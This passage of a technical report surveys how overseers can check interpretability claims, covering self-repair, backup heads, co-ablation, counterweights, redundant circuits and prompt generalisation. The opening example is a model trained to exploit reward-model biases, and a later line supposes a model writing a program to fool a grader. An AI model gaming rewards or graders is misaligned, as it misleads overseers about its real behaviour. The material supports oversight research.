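Another of their cases shows why a changed answer is a poor measure of a pathway's importance. They studied a model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model biases supported this answer only weakly, and several pathways that did not depend on them supported it more strongly. Yet steering against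 the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

Suppose the stronger pathways give "chocolate" 6 logits, the bias pathway gives it 1, and "vegetables" has 6.5. Removing the bias pathway changes the top answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables", although that pathway supplied only a seventh of the support for "chocolate". An overseer should therefore check how many logits an intervention removed and how many remained, as well as whether the answer changed.

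### Self-repair

Models can compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a component contributes 3 logits to the right answer's lead, and a normally idle backup restores 2 of them when the component is removed. Ablating the component then lowers the lead by only 1, so the component seems a third as important as it is. Ablating the backup alone doesn't change the lead, but ablating both lowers it by 3, even though the separate effects add up to only 1.

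The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a well-documented example. Its three name mover attention heads copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 logits to 2.29. Eight previously identified backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

Redundant components can have a much larger effect together than separate ablations show. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), ablating certain components of a transformer trained to sort lowered its accuracy by 3.1 percentage points when done one at a time and 43.8 when done together, averaged over ten training runs. These averages alone don't prove redundancy, because removing more components should do more damage anyway. But in one run, the separate ablations slightly raised accuracy,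 while the joint ablation lowered it from 73% to zero.

An overseer who has a plausible group of backups can look for redundancy by ablating the named components, the group, and both together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) makes this comparison in six models for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. The researchers ablated five known induction heads, the other heads in the same community, and the whole community. They had identified the community from the model's weights alone, so they needed no ablations to find the candidates.

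### Conditional Co-Ablation

Gong and colleagues offer a way to find candidates when nobody has suggested any. The analyst first supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The method then ablates every other head u twice, once with S intact and once with S removed, and compares the results:

score(u) = effect of ablating u with S removed − effect of ablating u with S intact

The effect is the squared size of the change in the logits, weighted so that changes to likely tokens count more. An idle backup gets a high score because it matters only when S is gone. Irrelevant heads and heads that matter equally in both conditions score about zero. The method needs two measurements per candidate and two for reference, or 284 for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small.

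Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant one. A spot check that repeats an agent's ablations of single components therefore can't find such a backup, however many components it covers.

They tested the method on the eight documented backups, and it ranked a random backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time. The best score that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time. Using the effect with S removed, without the subtraction, gave 75.8%. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, instead of the name movers, the method's figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads they removed, not just on the amount of damage.

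These percentages make the list look more accurate than it is, because only 8 of the 141 candidates were documented backups. Average precision, which would be 1 if all eight came first, was 0.557. Still, the top-ranked heads account for much of the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The original list of backups may therefore be incomplete.

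They also measured how closely a circuit's response to losing the name movers matched the full model's. The gap was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 with the documented backups and 0.24 with the top-ranked heads. Removing the top-ranked heads along with the name movers should have the same effect as removing the documented backups with them, but the resulting leads differed by 0.99 logits, not much less than the 1.24 for random heads.

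The results outside this circuit are weaker. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the scores correlated positively with how much of the repair each head carried, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, the heads the method chose completed a circuit for repeated sequences better than random heads did. In five of those models, they also did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads. An overseer can use the ranking to decide what to ablate next, but a low score doesn't rule a head out.

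The method also depends on the primary set, S. If a backup has its own backup, the overseer may have to add the first backup to S and run the search again. A parallel pathway that is always active and adds its own support doesn't become more important when S is removed, so it gets a low score. The experiments ranked only attention heads, so they would not have found a backup in an MLP layer.

### Backups and counterweights

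Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair occurs because the component that seems to compensate for an ablation was already responding to the ablated component. They call this responding component a counterweight.

Suppose again that a component contributes 3 logits, but a later component responds to it by subtracting 2. Ablating the first component removes both the 3 and the subtraction, so the measured loss is 1, as in the example with the backup. But here there is no second pathway to the answer, and 1 is the right measure of what the model loses.

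An overseer can tell these two cases apart by ablating the later component alone. Ablating an idle backup changes nothing, whereas ablating the counterweight raises the lead by 2. Freezing the later component at its normal output while ablating the main one doesn't distinguish them, because the lead falls by 3 in both cases, so the freezing test in *Conditional Co-Ablation* can't exclude a counterweight. The paper's score can exclude this simple kind of counterweight, because ablating it has a smaller effect when the main component is gone.

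Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, the "core", carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to various values and expressed each value v as a dose:

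λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two paired statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement under test. A dose of 1 keeps the activation at its normal value, −1 sets it to the partner's value, and 0 sets it to the midpoint, which carries no information about which statement is true.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so each is 1 away from the midpoint of 3. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is 3 below the midpoint. This triples the strength of the signal in both cases instead of removing it, and also reverses its direction on the true statement. If other components respond to this change, an experimenter could mistake their response for a repair.

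As the dose changed between 1 and −1, the contributions of later components changed along roughly straight lines:

contribution = own + γλ

The researchers tested 81 components downstream of the core, and the slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them. It was negative for 52, which makes them counterweights, and positive for 16. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two further doses with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat at first and then rise. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

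But a negative slope doesn't rule out another pathway, because the intercept, own, matters too. At a dose of 0, the core has the same value on both statements, so any support a later component still gives the right verdict must come by another route. A component with own = 0 and γ = −1 contributes nothing at that dose. At a dose of −1 it contributes +1 only because it opposes a reversed signal, though this can look like a rescue. A component with own = 2 and γ = −1 contributes 1 normally and 2 without the core's signal, so it belongs to another pathway. The IOI backups may be like this second component, since Gong and colleagues found that their direct contribution was already positive before the ablation. The two papers measure contributions differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

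The account is based mainly on one task with a one-word answer, and on components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Its practical lesson depends less on those details. An overseer who sees signs of self-repair should repeat the ablation at several strengths, including the midpoint between matched prompts.

Zero ablation can also mislead about what a component contributes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied from question to question. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no sign that they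 carry information about which country the question names.

### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a model can have several complete circuits for the same task in normal operation, as well as backups that take over after something fails. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the IOI task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, yet each chose the right name on every test example. This difference came from a deliberate search for alternatives, unlike the disagreements between analysis settings or the interchangeable circuits that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports for different inputs.

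In a further search they found a circuit of only three connections. When they banned any one of the three, they could still find another good circuit, so none was indispensable.

It is less clear that the intact model uses all these circuits. When the researchers removed only one of the two large circuits, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. The 96 shared connections may have been essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is inactive. In either case, an overseer who disabled the first circuit would have stopped the behaviour, although the second circuit could perform the task in isolation.

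Whether a circuit is the only one that can produce a behaviour depends on what happens to the rest of the model. Here, another circuit could produce the behaviour alone, but the model can't produce it on the examples tested once this circuit is removed, at least when the removed connections are set to zero.

### Checking every explanation in a tiny network

A complete search may not settle which explanation is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) carried out such a search on networks small enough to allow it, including one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

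They first listed the network's subcircuits and found many that reproduced its outputs without error. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, and several readings fitted the same circuit. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs of 0 or 1 gives 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if every value above 0.5 counts as "true", but AND if only values above 1.5 do.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. More than one algorithm can compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as the corresponding change in the network. The researchers tried two algorithms, and each matched perfectly in several places.

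These networks differ greatly from language models, and they have more neurons than XOR requires, which makes alternative explanations easier to find. But the interventions were exhaustive and the scores were perfect, so the ambiguity did not come from a lack of tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control the network. An overseer who wants to disable a behaviour may need only an explanation that predicts the effect of doing so, even if another explanation predicts it equally well.

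### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz exhaustively searched groups of neurons in pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, starting from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B had answered "Scar" to a riddle about The Lion King, but it answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. The random control showed that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether other neurons could have the same effect.

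Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he selected twelve neurons and set them to the values they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This shifted the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Doing the same with twelve random neurons never had this effect. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

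Changing the answer rarely required the full group of neurons. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives were rarer when the model was confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by 4 or more. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory, since he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the confident cases also involved different questions and models.

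Arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. Suppose each of twelve neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons reverse it, and the twelve contain two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine, and any two sets of nine drawn from the twelve overlap. In both cases, the neurons could all belong to one pathway. This explanation fits the data fairly well, because in Yavuz's groups the effect of a subset was close to a scaled sum of its neurons' effects. Two separate subsets that change the answer are therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms.

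For the same reason, finding no alternative subset in confident cases is weak evidence that no other pathway produces the behaviour. Yavuz searched only within the twelve selected neurons. In the four cases where intervening on all twelve did not change the answer, its lead was at least 4.6 logits, so the rest of the model must have supported the answer enough to keep it ahead. An agent that reports a unique subset has shown only that the subset is unique among the candidates it tried.

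### What a bounded search supports

Exhaustive search is quick only up to about twelve neurons. With 20 components, there are 190 pairs but 1,048,576 subsets. At a tenth of a second per test, testing every pair takes 19 seconds and testing every subset takes about 29 hours. With 40 components, testing every subset would take about 3,500 years. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and a frontier model has far more components.

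Testing all pairs of pathways is feasible but can miss a set of three. If pathways A, B and C feed an OR gate, the answer survives the removal of any one or two of them. Faster searches also have limited guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a search that finds a circuit in which removing any single part breaks faithfulness, using a number of evaluations that grows with the square of the model's size. The search doesn't guarantee that removing several parts together would also break faithfulness. Even that guarantee would only rule out surplus parts inside the circuit, not a second circuit outside it. In the OR gate example, A and B are each a minimal circuit on their own.

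The overseer can check whether another pathway exists without finding it, by disabling the whole named pathway at once and measuring how much of the answer's lead remains. This takes one intervention per prompt. If the named pathway is the only one, none of the lead should remain.

| Result | What she can say | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the pathway restores the answer | It is sufficient in that setting | Any number of other pathways |
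| Disabling it leaves much of the lead | Something else supports the answer | A backup, a parallel pathway or an incomplete ablation |
| Disabling it leaves no lead | Nothing else sustained the answer on these prompts | Damage to parts that another pathway shares, or an ablation that pushed against the answer |
| A search finds no other single component that matters once the pathway is gone | No single backup reached the chosen threshold | Two or more components that replace each other |

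If disabling the pathway leaves no lead, she should check that the model still does related tasks normally, such as naming the capital when the prompt states "Texas" outright. If it doesn't, she may have broken its ability to name capitals at all. She should also repeat the test with a milder ablation, because a strong one can cancel the support from a second pathway without altering that pathway.

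Suppose "Austin" leads other capitals by 4 logits, and the lead falls to 1 when a researcher neutralises the "Texas" features. She can report that the state step accounts for 3 of the 4 logits under this ablation. The result doesn't show that the direct path normally supplies the remaining logit, because a backup may have supplied it only after the intervention. If she wants to stop the behaviour, the source of that logit hardly matters, since it may be enough for the model to keep answering "Austin".

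## Whether the mechanism holds on untested prompts

An agent usually finds a mechanism on a small set of prompts and then describes it as the way the model performs a whole task. The sentence "the model finds the capital by first working out the state" doesn't mention any prompts. An overseer who relies on it may be extending the evidence in three ways:

- To more prompts from the same template, which is a fixed sentence with a blank, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing ___ is". The Oakland experiment tested one more prompt of this kind.
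- To other wordings of the task, such as "Dallas is in a state whose capital is", or the same question in Spanish.
- To ordinary text, where the task comes up in the middle of something else, such as a news story about a Dallas company that lobbies the state government.

### What twenty passes establish

Suppose an overseer draws 20 cities at random from a list, puts each into the template and repeats the agent's intervention on each prompt. A prompt passes if the intervention changes the answer as the claim predicts. A correct answer without the intervention isn't enough, because the model might have produced it through a different mechanism.

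If the claim fails on a share f of the prompts, the probability that all 20 pass is (1 − f)^20. With a failure rate of 10%, this probability is still 12%, so a clean result doesn't rule out that rate. The usual 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

After 20 passes out of 20, a checker can say with 95% confidence that the claim fails on fewer than 13.9% of the prompts. It takes 59 passes without a failure to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. A single failure among the 20 raises the bound to 21.6%.

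The bound applies only to the population she drew the prompts from. Suppose this template accounts for 30% of the prompts she cares about and the rest use other wordings. Because she has no results for the other wordings, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.3 × 13.9% + 70%, or about 74%.

Twenty prompts built from a few templates give less evidence than 20 independent prompts. Suppose she tests five cities in each of four templates, and whether the mechanism holds depends entirely on the template. The five prompts in a template then pass or fail together, so she has only four independent results. If all four templates pass, the upper bound on the share of failing templates is 53%. With 20 templates and one city each, the bound would be 13.9% again, but only if she drew the templates at random from the wordings that people actually use. She would usually have to approximate this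 by sampling real requests.

A pass also needs a definition that works on single prompts, and the usual faithfulness scores can be misleading there. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define a circuit's unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

where Q measures how much the preference for the right answer changes between a contrasting prompt and the original one. If Q is 0.80 for the model and 0.70 for the circuit, U is 0.125. If Q is 0.05 for the model and 0.15 for the circuit, the difference is again 0.10, but U is 2. Wu and colleagues conclude that extremely poor scores on individual prompts often come from this division and not from a bad circuit. An overseer could instead set a limit on the difference, as long as she does so before seeing the results.

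### One task, several circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how often a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They used the IOI task, addition, completing repeated sequences, and entity binding, in which a model has to remember which things go together. For example, a prompt might put a coin in box A and a ring in box B, then end with "Box B contains the", which the model should continue with "ring".

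They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, which differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. For each variant, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They scored faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a contrasting prompt. G is the full model, C is the circuit with all other components set to their values on the contrasting prompt, and ∅ is the model with every component set to those values.

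In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on new questions about the first item but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. An agent that always asked about the first item would have reported a high score on held-out prompts, and a spot check with the same template would have confirmed it.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs (32%), each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that two different mechanisms share some parts.

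These totals depend heavily on one task, because entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine pairs for repeated sequences transferred in both directions, but only three of the 21 IOI pairs did. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed whenever the loss exceeded the noise in their measurements, so many of the failures may be much smaller than the drop from 0.93 to 0.27. The seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant are the clearest evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms.

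If an overseer asks the agent to search on a mixture of wordings, a high score on that mixture would still not settle the question. Rai and colleagues combined addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the circuits found on each task separately. Yet those separate circuits scored only 0.12 and −0.17 on each other's task, so they were clearly different.

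The mixed circuit was largely a combination of the addition and entity-binding circuits. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. If the two circuits had come from two wordings of one task, an agent could have described the mixed circuit as a single mechanism.

Averaging can also hide a circuit's failure on one wording. Suppose 90% of the test prompts ask about the first item and 10% about the eighth. If the model's logit differences are about the same on both, a circuit with the scores above would average about 0.86. A common target in circuit searches is at least 0.80, so this circuit would pass. The overseer should therefore ask for the score for each wording as well as the average.

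When nobody knows which wordings matter, researchers may be able to use the model's activations to group prompts. Rai and colleagues estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and search for a circuit in each group. They tested this on the seven pairs where neither circuit had worked on the other variant. All the IOI prompts, and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding prompts, fell into groups dominated by one variant. In four of the seven pairs, the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants. Random grouping produced the same result in two pairs.

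For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers had also supplied the number of groups, which an overseer wouldn't know. She could still sample some prompts from each group, which would make a spot check more likely to find a second mechanism.

### Circuits that change with the template

Wu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in individual prompts. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates, and found a circuit for each prompt separately. In the subject-verb agreement task, the model has to choose "is" after "The book on the table" and "are" after "The books on the table". For this task in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections.

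Circuits overlap within groups, so the difference between groups is probably not just noise from searching on single prompts. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in IOI, in a year-comparison task, and in a second small model, Pythia-160M. They argue that nobody can list every possible template, so finding a circuit for a whole task may be infeasible. If so, an overseer who disables a circuit can't be sure what will happen when someone phrases the request in a new way. Wu and colleagues also trained models to use fewer connections, hoping to force all templates through one circuit, but found no strong evidence that this solved the problem.

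But the near-zero overlap only shows which connections the search selected. If a model has several redundant routes to the same result, the search might select different routes for different templates even though any of them would work for every template.

### Different connections with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varies how common the words in a prompt are while keeping the task fixed. In the main task, copying, the model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and it should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

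In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from the search. Two such circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, and two circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39.

The researchers then tested what the differences did. They started with the core of connections that appeared in all five conditions and added the connections found only for one band. They measured how much this raised accuracy on that band and on the others:

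transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same condition

If the added connections performed a special computation for rare words, they should help little with common ones, and the ratio should be near 0. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, which gives a ratio of 0.97. Across the five models, the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for copying and from 0.94 to 0.99 in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement.

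Whole circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections that the others used. An overseer who had only a circuit for common words would have an incomplete account of how the model copies rarer ones.

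A test that usually finds successful transfer might miss failures, so the researchers built a case where transfer should fail. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads in the later layers and recall depended on the MLPs.

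The researchers ran the same circuit search and transfer tests on these six models. Two circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for two circuits for different rules. The transfer efficiency between rules was −0.056, so the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control makes the high ratios for word frequency much stronger evidence, although a clean split in a small purpose-built model is easier to detect than a partial one in a pretrained model.

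### How both findings can be right

The findings conflict only if overlap and transfer measure the same thing. Overlap compares the connections in two circuits. Transfer measures whether one circuit can do the other's work. The results put together show how loosely the two are related:

| Circuits compared | Average or median overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying words from different frequency bands, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | Added connections keep 97% of their benefit |
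| Copying and recall, small trained models | 0.21 | Added connections give no benefit |
| Task variants with two-way transfer | 0.54 | Works in both directions |
| Task variants with one-way transfer | 0.55 | Works in one direction |
| Task variants without transfer | 0.45 | Fails in both directions |

Among Rai and colleagues' variants, pairs with no transfer in either direction had the lowest overlap, but pairs with two-way transfer shared no more of their connections than pairs with one-way transfer. The copying circuits transferred well, even though they overlapped less than the pairs with no transfer. Overlap also depends on circuit size and search method, so figures from different studies aren't strictly comparable.

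A model may not perform the same computation on two prompts even if it uses the same components for both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work by Franco and others in which an attention head in the IOI circuit kept its general role across prompt templates but carried different internal signals.

The distinction between overlap and transfer doesn't explain everything, because Rai and colleagues measured transfer directly and often found that it failed. The kind of change to the prompt probably matters too. The model can process a rare word in the same way as a common one, but it may have to find information differently to answer a question about the eighth item. The copying study may also have overstated transfer, because its search kept or removed each connection at all token positions together. It therefore treated two kinds of prompt as using the same connection even if they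 used it at different positions.

An overseer can't assume that circuits with different parts are interchangeable. Mahale's circuits were not, though they came from varying the analysis settings rather than the inputs. She should run the agent's circuit on prompts with the new wording and measure whether it still produces the behaviour. This doesn't require a new search.

The test has to keep only the connections the agent named. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In the copying study, this looser test raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A circuit could therefore seem to transfer because of connections the agent never included in its claim.

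### Ordinary text

Templates make experiments easier because the researcher knows what each word is for. Ordinary text lacks this structure, and a component's role on a template may be uncommon elsewhere.

Based on the IOI task, earlier researchers had described an attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked this description after an AI agent's experiments failed to show the pattern consistently. On 150 examples from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. If each example counts once, the sampling error is about 8 percentage points either way.

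The head may still perform the described role in the IOI circuit. It may also give the previous token a good deal of attention in some of the other 58% of cases, since the measure counts only the highest value. But an overseer who read "previous-token head" as a general description would be wrong about what the head mainly attends to in most cases. Such a claim should specify the inputs on which the component has the role.

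Other mechanisms hold up better. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B with just 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process whether the subject is singular or plural, the head carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb.

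The researchers found the circuit on sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is", then tested it on other structures and on sentences from Wikipedia. They measured necessity as the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, then divided the resulting change in preference by the change from switching the whole sentence.

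| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase before the verb (original template) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject, which is its own subject | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with a different subject | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked on new subjects and verbs and under most changes to the templates, but it failed on prompts with an adverb added at the end. This may be because the adverb occupies the position where the circuit normally selects the verb, but the failure alone doesn't establish that. An overseer who had tested all five sentence types in the table would have missed this failure.

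The Wikipedia result is encouraging, but the test was narrower than "ordinary text" suggests. It used 80 examples, and the researchers wrote the contrasting version of each sentence by hand. Many of the sentences have much the same structure as the original template, such as "The budget of the film is" and "The peak of the roof is". The test shows that the circuit works on natural vocabulary, but it gives less evidence about long or unusual sentences.

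This success across templates seems to conflict with the separate groups that Wu and colleagues found for the same task, but the studies used different models, and one compared connections while the other tested function. Yao and colleagues also describe their circuit as the main channel for agreement, not the complete mechanism. A second attention head and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the information, and these parts could vary more between templates.

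The mechanism can also change while the prompts stay the same. Early in training, Pythia-1B handled 99% of the test pairs correctly and relied mainly on one attention head. By the end of training, it relied mainly on another, and its accuracy was 95%. An overseer should therefore repeat the check if the developer trains the model further, even if the model's answers on the test prompts have hardly changed.

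### Measuring whether the circuit is active

Nobody can test every prompt, so it would help to know from the activations whether a claimed mechanism is at work on a new one. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried this on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,000 sums, once in digits ("44 + 22 =") and once each in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

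For each model, they identified the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to its answers on sums written in digits, and called these the numeric circuit. They then measured how much the same neurons contributed on each sum written in words. The measurement compares the model's own answers to a sum and to the same sum with plus and minus swapped, so it doesn't require the correct answer.

The model almost always got the sum wrong when the numeric circuit contributed little. A larger contribution made a correct answer more likely, but the model could still fail for other reasons.

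Part of this asymmetry comes from the low accuracy on sums in words. In Italian, always predicting failure would have been right about 93% of the time for the median model. But the circuit's contribution also distinguished correct from incorrect answers within a language. The correlation between contribution and correctness was positive and statistically significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, with a median of 0.38, and in 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. Patching the circuit's neurons confirmed that their effect on the answer predicted success, as their estimated contribution did.

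An overseer who only wants to predict wrong answers may be able to use a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this uncertainty explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the circuit did in English (11.9% versus 11.0%) and much more in Spanish (20.4% versus 5.3%). The circuit measure adds information about whether the model is using the same neurons as before, but it can't show that they are performing the same calculation, as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge.

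For a mechanism claim, the measure would be most useful for choosing prompts. An overseer could compute the named circuit's contribution on thousands of new prompts and run her interventions on those where it is lowest, because the claim is most likely to fail there. She would need to keep these results separate from her random sample, because the 13.9% bound applies only to prompts drawn at random. Failures among the selected prompts show where the claim stops holding, but their frequency can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate.

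## Whether the claim carries over to frontier models

Most of the experiments described so far used models with a few billion parameters or fewer, because these models need little compute and anyone can download them. An overseer is more likely to need the claim for a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. She has to ask whether the larger model has the same mechanism and whether the tools and checks work as well on it.

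When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. The absence of these features in the other half doesn't by itself show whether the model didn't plan or the transcoder lacked a feature for the planned word.

### What changes with size

Frontier models have more features to label. The experts in *DECODE* judged about 100 features in a two-hour session. At that pace, one person would need 600,000 hours, or about 300 working years, to judge all 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An overseer needs to judge only the features in the agent's graph, but the 458 grouped features in Birardi and Paulo's Dallas graph would still take about nine hours.

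Larger models also tend to have more layers, which allows longer chains of features. If every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, only 11% of the output's support remains after ten steps. A cross-layer transcoder shortens these paths, but may do so by skipping steps that the model takes.

A larger model has more components, so more rival circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, and a thorough search becomes too slow. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in Pythia-1B, a search that tests connections one at a time found a circuit with 93% accuracy, while a faster search based on gradients found a circuit of the same size with 6% accuracy. Tripling the circuit's size raised its accuracy only to 58%. An agent that switches to the faster method for a larger model may therefore get a worse circuit even if the mechanism is just as simple.

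Frontier models also do longer tasks. An attribution graph explains one output token, which is enough when the answer is a single word like "Austin". A model that works on a program for an hour may write 20,000 tokens, each with its own graph. An overseer who suspects that the model wrote the program to fool a grader won't know which of those graphs to read.

A rerun or an intervention requires the model's weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of their most capable models, so an outsider can usually only send prompts and read the answers.

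### The same mechanism at different sizes

A claim about a small model often refers to parts that have no counterpart in a larger one. For example, "the ninth head in layer nine" of GPT-2 small has no counterpart in a model with 80 layers. The overseer first has to restate the claim in terms of what the parts do, such as "some attention heads find the name that appears only once and copy it to the output". She can test this version in any model that performs the task, but it is vaguer and so easier to satisfy. Some of MechEvalAgent's transfer tests required even less, only a rough similarity between early layers.

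In an early large-scale test in 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The standard methods still worked at this scale, and patching helped the researchers identify a small set of heads and MLP layers that mattered for the output. Some heads seemed to select the correct letter partly by its position in the list. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation covered only part of what the heads did.

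Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared the same tasks across models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm and the types of component often recurred at different sizes. The particular heads that carried out the algorithm could change during training while the algorithm stayed the same, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. This supports carrying over a claim about what the components do, but not a list of the components or a count of them.

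Differences between sizes are also hard to interpret without knowing how much models of the same size differ from one another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined versions of Pythia-14M trained from different random seeds. In every version, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same stage of training. This consistency is encouraging, but the model is very small and attending to the previous token is one of the simplest things a head can do.

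Induction heads provide a more direct comparison. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counted them in five models:

| Model | Heads in the induction circuit | Heads in the model |
|---|---|---|
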